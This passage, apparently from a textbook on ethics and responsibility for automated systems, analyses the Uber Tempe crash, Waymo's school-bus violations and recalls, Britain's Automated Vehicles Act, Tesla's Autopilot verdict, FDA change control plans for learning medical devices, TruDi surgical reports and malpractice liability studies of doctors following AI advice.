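Uber was running an experiment, and Herzberg was in effect one of its subjects. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose definition of experimental technology Miller and colleagues applied to Tay, argues that introducing many new technologies is also an experiment on people. Some risks show up only in ordinary use, so developers and regulators cannot rely on predicting them. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes treating the introduction of such a technology as a social experiment and judging it by principles adapted from medical research. He derives 16 conditions from the same four principles of medical ethics that Mittelstadt discussed.

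One condition is that the experimenters contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. Uber did so to some extent, since the software worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance, at no more than 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. But within those limits Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking and reduced the crew. A related condition is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. Uber already had a closed course and motorised dummies for training its operators, so it could have found out there how the software reacted to jaywalkers.

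Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, but nobody can ask everyone who might cross a road. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with several other conditions. The experimenters should inform the people affected, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the people affected should be able to influence it and to withdraw. Arizona's elected governor had given a kind of approval by executive order, but the order permitted such tests in general and involved no review of Uber's plans. Residents of Tempe could see the cars but had no way of knowing how the software handled someone outside a crosswalk, and they could withdraw only by staying off the streets. Van de Poel also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people. Herzberg had no home address, according to the local fire department, and was unlikely to benefit much from self-driving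 taxis.

Experimenters should also scale up gradually, so that early mistakes do limited damage and teach them something. Uber enlarged its fleet while cutting the number of people in each car, apparently reassured by how well the tests were going. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly

50,000 × 11.2 = 560,000 miles

Uber's record of 560,000 miles on the route without a death was almost no evidence of how likely its cars were to kill. According to the NTSB, 36,560 people died on US highways in 2018. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate was about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.006 deaths in 560,000 miles. Even a car 50 times as dangerous as the average would have had a better than 70% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. After the crash, Uber restarted on a one-mile loop at 25 mph, an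 example of gradual scaling.

Uber's engineers regularly studied video of the road because it helped them improve the software, but hardly anybody looked at the video of the operators. Van de Poel's condition on monitoring is about watching for risks, and the operators were one of the main risks in this experiment.

He also requires that the experimenters be able and willing to stop. Uber was clearly able to, since it halted road tests everywhere the day after the crash. But it seems to have had no criterion for stopping before someone died, such as a set number of phone violations or near misses with pedestrians. It introduced a procedure for any employee to request a halt to testing on safety grounds only after the crash.

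Much of this was already wrong under ordinary engineering ethics. Rules against removing a safeguard without replacing it, or assuming that an untested backup will work, are far older than self-driving cars. Van de Poel's framework is useful chiefly because it requires a developer to justify exposing the public to the technology at all, and requires somebody else to agree. A company with an excellent safety department could still fail this test. The framework's weakness is that it does not settle how to trade one condition against another. Self-driving cars might eventually prevent many deaths, and a regulator who insisted on every condition in full could delay them for years.

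Pennsylvania came closer to meeting these conditions in July 2018, when it published guidance for companies that wanted to test there. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Applicants had to show that they had already tested in simulation and on closed courses, and explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a lone operator. Six companies applied, and the state sent questions back to all of them before approving any. But applying was voluntary, and the guidance covered only cars with a person inside, so it offered no model for the laws on driverless services that other states were beginning to write.

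## Robotaxis and the laws that make a company answer for the driving

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody behind the wheel, so there is no operator to prosecute the way Arizona prosecuted Vasquez. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. In September 2025 its cars started driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every state.

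One of these incidents took place in Atlanta on 22 September. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and away down the other side. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about the incident. It thought there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

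Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

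### Getting out of the bus's way

Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had long included features to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

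Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because changed predictions combined badly with older features that had caused no such trouble before. Nobody had written an instruction to pass a stopped bus. Waymo found the fault only on the road, through its own fleet monitoring and a rise in such events.

The kind of harm was still foreseeable, and a stopped school bus is an obvious test case for every new release. But an ordinary test could have missed this fault, because the fault would have appeared only if the simulated car had also classified itself as being in the way.

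### Whether the correction worked

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to correct the fault ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed the correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its filing listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the lawyer for Austin's school district wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo vouched for its software updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the correction. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December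 but declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change them.

The violations continued, and the district had counted 20 by December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*) and 23 by January (Education Week, 2026). On 23 January the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation.

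One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for an Austin bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a prompt to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Correcting the software's priorities would not have helped, because the software was right to stop and a person gave it the wrong answer. The assistant is also an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone.

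On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars, which will examine whether the correction was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. That looks damning, but the period before the correction lasted only about nine weeks and the period after it nearly a year. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks and 15 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. (The figures are invented.) Most would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from

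10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 to 15 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.4

The real totals are confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The public evidence therefore shows that the software fix did not end the violations, but not whether it failed or removed one cause and left others. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not ruled on this.

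Waymo's cars caused other surprises besides those involving school buses. In January one struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. In May Waymo recalled its software because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. At the end of November it issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some cars had driven into closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

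### Safer than people, on average

Waymo also publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers, and the results are very good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
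| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules oblige the company to file. The human figures come from police records in the same cities, excluding freeways, with an adjustment for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo also raised the human rate for injuries. This matters less than a sceptic might suspect. If one takes the adjustment out again, the human rate falls to

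3.77 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.56

and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower. The figure for serious crashes rests on about three events, where human drivers would have had about 58. Treating the human rate as exact, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 99% fewer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, found much the same when it studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police, although the rate in Austin was 4% higher on a small sample. The comparison is limited because the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, since at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles.

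Waymo comfortably passes the test that Vallor and Bekey proposed, a failure rate markedly lower than the average human's. Its cars were in about 183 crashes with injuries, where average drivers would have been in about 1,024. That is a strong reason to allow robotaxis, but it does not settle who should answer when one of them hurts somebody. Even a surgeon with the best record in the country has to answer for operating on the wrong knee. Nobody can name the people who would have been hurt in the 841 crashes that were avoided, but those hurt in the 183 can ask what happened to them and whether someone could have prevented it.

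The average also leaves out the school bus violations because none of them caused a collision, although a car that passes a bus while a child is crossing has plainly done something wrong. The cars share their software, so all 3,067 had the same fault, which could endanger children at more bus stops than one careless driver could.

### Britain's answer

Austin could ticket Waymo because Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator of the car when it breaks a traffic rule. But the tickets were $300 each, so all 23 of the district's violations would have cost $6,900. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a more thorough attempt to transfer a driver's responsibilities to a company.

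Under the Act, a vehicle must first pass a self-driving test by being able to travel safely and legally with no human controlling it or watching the road to intervene. Ministers must issue principles explaining what counts as safe, and these must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is more demanding than Waymo's comparison with the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful and competent driver in Texas would also almost never pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

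Next, a company must take responsibility for the vehicle. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity, and it will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and it must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test, including after software updates, for as long as the authorisation lasts.

The Act protects the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person is not criminally liable for how it drives, but they remain responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition. The car may signal them to take over, but it must give them enough time to respond. If they don't respond in that time, they lose the immunity. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties, including overseeing the journey.

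If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, nobody gets a driving conviction. Instead, the government can order the company to correct the problem or make amends to the people affected, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations can require companies to collect and report safety information, and each company may have to nominate an individual who is responsible for that information. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or 14 if the case involves a death or serious injury. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out how to prevent them, without assigning blame.

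Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The scheme would have handled the Austin incident of 12 January fairly well if Waymo had been both the authorised entity and the operator, because Waymo would have had to answer for the remote assistant as well as the software. Responsibility would be less clear if one company built the car and another employed the assistant, since each could blame the other.

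Most of the Act is not yet in force. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It brought forward only the permit scheme for passenger services, so that pilots could start from spring 2026. Nobody therefore knows yet how strictly regulators will apply the careful-driver standard or how large the fines will be.

### When the driver is supposed to be watching

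The British immunity does not cover driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but require a person to supervise them. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example, and a jury in Miami had to divide the fault for a crash involving it.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers agreed that he was partly to blame but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had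 encouraged them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

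The jury divided the fault between the driver and the company, which nobody did in Tempe, where only the person in the seat was punished and Uber settled before any court could apportion fault. A driver who looks for his phone while pressing the accelerator is clearly careless, but the jury evidently thought that a company which profits from drivers' trust should expect some of them to trust it too much. Still, a percentage is a rough measure of fault. The jurors chose theirs six years after the crash, with no agreed scale for comparing a moment's inattention with years of design decisions, and another jury might well have chosen 10% or 60%.

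The British Act tries to prevent the confusion by making it an offence to market a vehicle not authorised as self-driving in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The company answers for the driving unless a person must watch the road, in which case that person is the driver. This rule is clearer than dividing fault after each death, but it gives no new protection to victims of supervised systems, which most partly automated cars now on the road use.

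### A ticket with no driver to give it to

Police in California wrote tickets for moving violations to drivers, so they had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn and could only let it go and tell the company.

Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless services. The notice carries no automatic fine. It is meant to give the DMV a record of each violation, so that the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if a pattern emerges.

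Restrictions on a company's permit are the more serious threat, as Waymo learned in November. Its recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers reports that keeping the cars off freeways is the remedy for now. The school-bus correction, by contrast, left the cars on the same streets at the same hours, and more than a year after the first incident federal regulators are still asking whether it worked. It is safer to keep a car out of a situation when nobody can yet predict how the car will handle it.

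### Does a company feel responsible?

Laws of this kind make it easy to find a defendant, but a critic can object that they weaken individuals' sense of responsibility. A person who nearly runs over a child is usually horrified, and drives more carefully afterwards. If a company is answerable for the driving, each engineer, manager and remote assistant may assume that someone else is responsible, and the fines become a business expense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. Waymo's refusal to suspend its service at school hours gives the objection some force, because an individual driver whom a school had reported 19 times would have been under heavy pressure to stop.

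Defenders of company responsibility can reply that a company can correct thousands of cars in a fortnight, while a driver's conscience improves only that driver. The company also has the crash data and the engineers, and it decides when to release new software. Individuals within the company can also remain responsible. The recall filing shows that a Field Safety Committee made one decision on a particular date and a Safety Board made another, so their members could be asked to explain those decisions. Under the 2010 rules on computing artefacts, sharing a decision with a committee would not excuse them.

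This reply is persuasive about prevention, provided that the penalty is large enough for managers to notice. The freeway ban was clearly large enough, but a few thousand dollars in tickets was not. The reply is weaker on personal responsibility. Britain's Act partly meets the objection by letting prosecutors pursue the person a company nominates to handle safety information. But that offence concerns dishonesty and concealment. If a manager honestly reported every incident and still decided to keep the cars running past schools, they would have broken no criminal law in that part of the Act, and any penalty would fall on the company.

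## Medical devices whose software learns or changes after approval

In 2017 the philosopher Paula Boddington considered whether surgical robots are an issue for AI ethics or simply for medicine. A European Parliament report had said the EU must look at these robots, particularly their safety and the training of the surgeons who use them. Boddington replied that regulators, professional bodies and patients' groups already scrutinise surgeons and medical devices closely. She agreed that the robots deserved attention but saw no particular reason to think the existing scrutiny inadequate. The robots remained under the surgeon's control, and she noted that their lack of autonomy was relevant to her conclusion.

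This cautious judgement fits Mittelstadt's later point that medicine has institutions that AI development lacks. But it barely covers a device that misleads the surgeon steering it, or one whose software changes after a regulator approves it.

### Sinus surgery before and after AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi's software would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks, but the surgeon still does all the cutting.

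Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compares the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after AI was added to TruDi. In about three years on the market without AI, TruDi was the subject of seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in two others a major artery was damaged and the patient had a stroke.

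Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022. Donna Fernihough, who had her operation in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify these claims. If Acclarent did knowingly accept such a high error rate for a device used inside people's skulls, it was careless in the ordinary sense, and the case has little to do with unpredictability.

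Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any injury. In its view, the reports show only that TruDi was in use during operations where something went wrong.

### What injury reports can prove

The figures look alarming. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. But nobody has published the number of operations. Suppose surgeons used TruDi 2,000 times a year before the change and 20,000 times a year afterwards. (The figures are invented.) The rates would then be

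2.7 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1.3 per thousand operations before, and 25 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1.3 per thousand after

and the AI would have made no difference. If the number of operations stayed the same, the rate of reports really did rise ninefold. Even then, surgeons might have become readier to report problems, or some other alteration to the software might have caused them.

That last possibility is real. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using TruDi with certain curettes (scraping instruments) until they had installed updated software, because the display could show the tip of the curette in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The recall supports the general complaint that TruDi could mislead surgeons about position. It does not explain Ralph's stroke, since her surgeon was using a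 balloon, or show that machine learning caused any of the problems.

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may duplicate one another and cannot establish who or what was at fault. The manufacturer usually holds the evidence needed to do so. Medtronic, for example, was the subject of at least 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. It reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one of these events. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with the data display, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders largely have to trust its conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, could reconstruct the last six seconds before the Tempe crash from the car's data.

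Reuters also found reasons to doubt how well devices are scrutinised before they go on sale. New drugs need clinical trials, but most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients. Their makers can instead point to an earlier authorised device, which may have had no AI in it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices under similar rules. Early in 2025, the FDA unit that specialised in testing such software lost about 15 of its roughly 40 scientists. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards as ever and is still recruiting. But in trusting medical scrutiny, Boddington assumed that there would be enough people to do it.

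### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement suits a hip implant better than a neural network, which its makers may want to retrain whenever they have new data. Congress has therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives its current advice on writing one.

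FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists each planned change, whether people or the software itself will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at particular sites. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and what results each version must achieve. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, with those of the original device. It must also consider how changing one function affects the others, the kind of interaction that caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

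A hypothetical classifier flags possible melanomas in photographs of moles. The FDA authorises it with a sensitivity of 94% (the share of melanomas it flags) and a specificity of 85% (the share of harmless moles it doesn't flag). Dermatologists complain about false alarms, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the classifier to reduce them, using new photographs from the same type of camera. But the manufacturer must test each new version on photographs not used in training, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must not fall below 90%.

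The retrained version flags 920 of the 1,000 melanomas in the test, or 92%. The interval is

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.92 ± 0.017

so its lower end is 90.3% and the new version just passes. With only 200 melanomas in the test, the same 92% would have had a lower end of 88.2% and failed. A good protocol therefore fixes the size of the test as well as the score. It should also limit the number of attempts. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck, but if the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, each on fresh photographs, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

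Suppose the specificity has risen to 90%. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have melanoma, the results would change as follows.

| | Melanomas missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised version | 6 | 1,485 |
| Retrained version | 8 | 990 |

The new version gives 495 fewer people a false alarm and misses two more cancers. Whoever set the floor at 90% made a moral judgement about whether such a trade is an improvement, before anybody had seen the new software. This is an advantage of the plan, because a regulator can examine the judgement before the manufacturer has a finished product to defend. However, a 90% floor may be too low for a device that started at 94%, since the impact assessment is supposed to show that the device will remain as safe and effective as it was.

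The average can also hide a serious failure in one group of patients. If the test set had 900 melanomas on light skin and 100 on dark skin, the new version could find 855 of the first group (95%) and only 65 of the second (65%), and the total would still be 920. A protocol that set a minimum detection rate for each group would catch this, provided that it grouped patients by skin colour.

### What the plan leaves out

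A predetermined change control plan covers only changes that the manufacturer has described in advance and can test. In an FDA example, software highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug, and the plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer can retrain the software to speed up processing by 20% without a new application if accuracy remains equivalent. Using the software with a different dose of the drug would require a new application, because the plan does not mention that change and it could affect safety. Changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so software that classifies moles could not become a test for eczema.

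A retrained version that misses its target also falls outside the plan. The manufacturer must then work out whether that version needs a new application, and it usually will. Manufacturers are not required to have a plan.

The plan also does not help when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. A clinic might buy a new camera, or start seeing patients unlike those in the test photographs. The plan requires tests only when someone modifies the device, so the classifier may get worse every month without anyone noticing unless they monitor it in use.

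Plans can cover devices that learn continuously and update themselves, although the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss these with the agency first and to limit how far an automatic update can go. A plan restricts which versions may reach a patient, though it does not remove Matthias's worry about checking such machines. It also specifies when to test and what score is good enough, which adds some of the detail missing from ACM's principle 2.5, which calls for "frequent reassessment". A manufacturer that has signed such a plan can hardly say that the machine developed beyond its control, because the manufacturer chose how much the machine could change.

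### What the doctor owes the patient

Regulators deal mainly with the manufacturer, but the doctor treating the patient has duties that long predate AI. Doctors must be competent with their tools, obtain informed consent, and explain their decisions. In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals something about these professional obligations that is true regardless of AI.

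Doctors can use an AI tool competently without understanding its weights. A surgeon using TruDi needs to know how far the displayed position can be from the real one, which instruments the current software supports, and how to check the position by other means. For informed consent, patients should hear about anything that would reasonably affect their decision, which might include the tool's error rate for people like them and the doctor's financial interests. According to Reuters, the surgeon in both Texas operations had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by the end of 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Many patients would want to know about these payments before agreeing to an operation, whatever the courts decide about the strokes.

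Explanation is harder, because it may be impossible to say why a neural network classified a particular tumour as benign. The philosopher Alex London points out that medicine has never been very transparent either. Doctors often cannot explain how they form an overall impression of a patient, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. This is a fair defence of using opaque tools that have performed well in trials, but doctors should still explain their own part in the decision, such as why they trusted the tool in this case and what they would have done without it.

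The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 that treats AI as a tool and holds doctors responsible for how they respond to it. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a medical rationale, and one who departs from it should record why. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has emphasised the responsibilities of others. Its 2019 policy holds that liability should fall on those best placed to know a system's risks and avert harm, and that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. Each position suits the organisation that holds it, but the two are compatible, because a doctor can be responsible for relying on a tool while its maker is liable for a defect in it. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that American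 malpractice law still generally assigns negligence to the doctor, and that claims against AI suppliers remain limited.

### The radiologist who deferred

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a case that these duties do not seem to cover. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong. He defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

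They believe that such a case leaves four gaps. Nobody could anticipate which patient the system would get wrong, nobody can explain to the family how it reached its answer, nobody is clearly accountable for the harm, and nobody can be sure of preventing the same mistake next time. They don't think these gaps can be denied on the grounds that the radiologist met the accepted standard of care, because that assumes without argument that the standard is morally good enough. Nor do they accept that responsibility lies entirely with the person who chose to use the system. Many people contributed to the outcome, they argue, and it is odd to blame the human alone for a decision precisely because he shared it with a machine.

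They propose that the people involved share responsibility that they do not strictly deserve. Doctors and hospitals would explain and account for past harm, while programmers and their companies would anticipate and correct problems. The radiologist might tell the family that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed in his duty. The hospital might help with the financial losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the system. Like Kiener, on whose work they draw, they want people to stop answering complaints by insisting on their innocence.

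The division of labour sensibly reflects who can do what. A change control plan gives the developer a practical way to do its part, at least for corrections the plan already covers. The philosophical argument for it is weaker. Lang and colleagues say that refusing to take responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy. Yet they also argue that anyone who adopts an opaque system knowingly accepts ignorance about its errors, and that this ignorance is culpable. If it is culpable, these people already deserve some blame, so they are not volunteering when they take responsibility. If it is not, a hospital whose insurer advises it to admit nothing can refuse without deserving criticism, and the families may get very little. Compensation probably cannot depend on volunteers, which is one reason for product liability law. The EU has recently extended its product liability law to software.

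The radiologist may also be more to blame than Lang and colleagues suppose. He reasons that the system is more likely to be right than he is, but a biopsy can be justified even when cancer is unlikely. In breast imaging, American radiologists normally recommend one when the chance of cancer is above 2%. If the system were right in 95% of the cases where it says "benign" and he says "malignant", the remaining 5% chance of cancer would still be more than enough for a biopsy. Lang and colleagues mention that Google's breast-screening system, which made fewer errors than American radiologists on average, missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test had found. A competent doctor should know how to weigh his own disagreement as evidence, even when the system is more accurate than he is.

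### Blame for following and for overruling

Doctors may also defer to an AI system because they fear being sued. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. Participants read about an ovarian cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. Participants imagined they were deciding a malpractice case and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

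The analysis included 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans from the general public and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judges appoint, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. These were the average ratings:

| What the doctor did | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
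| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans' ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the doctor's choice of dose, whichever dose it was, and about 0.3 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. The German public cared more about the dose than about the AI. German doctors tended to care more about the AI, and rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. This should worry anyone who expects expert witnesses to defend a colleague's independent judgement. But the differences are small, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought all four decisions were defensible.

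Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, and their results support this for a routine tool and a single case. They collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have shifted since. The study also did not tell participants how often the system was wrong, which a real court would probably hear about.

Another experiment suggests that a doctor's procedure can affect how jurors judge the same mistake. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI system had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. Reading twice is probably good practice,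 since the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result, but it takes time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, pointed out that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, because jurors will hold it against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. Medical boards want doctors to supervise these systems critically, but the threat of a lawsuit encourages doctors to agree with the AI.

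### Autonomous surgery on rabbits

The robots that Boddington had in mind are now common. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, controlling the robot's arms from a console. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still controlled the robots used in hospitals in September. Some demonstrations are also less autonomous than they look. According to *World First* (Cockerill, 2026), surgeons were operating the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026.

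In 2022 an experimental robot at Johns Hopkins University performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, but it needed specially marked tissue and a rigid plan. According to The Independent, its successor learned from videos and in 2025 carried out 17 tasks in a gallbladder removal, such as identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting. Science Friday notes that this second operation was on a dead pig.

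In the most advanced recent result, from Seoul, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to ordinary surgical instruments and recorded a surgeon removing rabbits' appendixes (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). They trained a neural network on 849 of these recordings, from four live rabbits. The network then controlled two robot arms, using an electrical cutting tool, and completed the operation in three of four other live rabbits. With so few animals, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result doesn't yet support conclusions about people.

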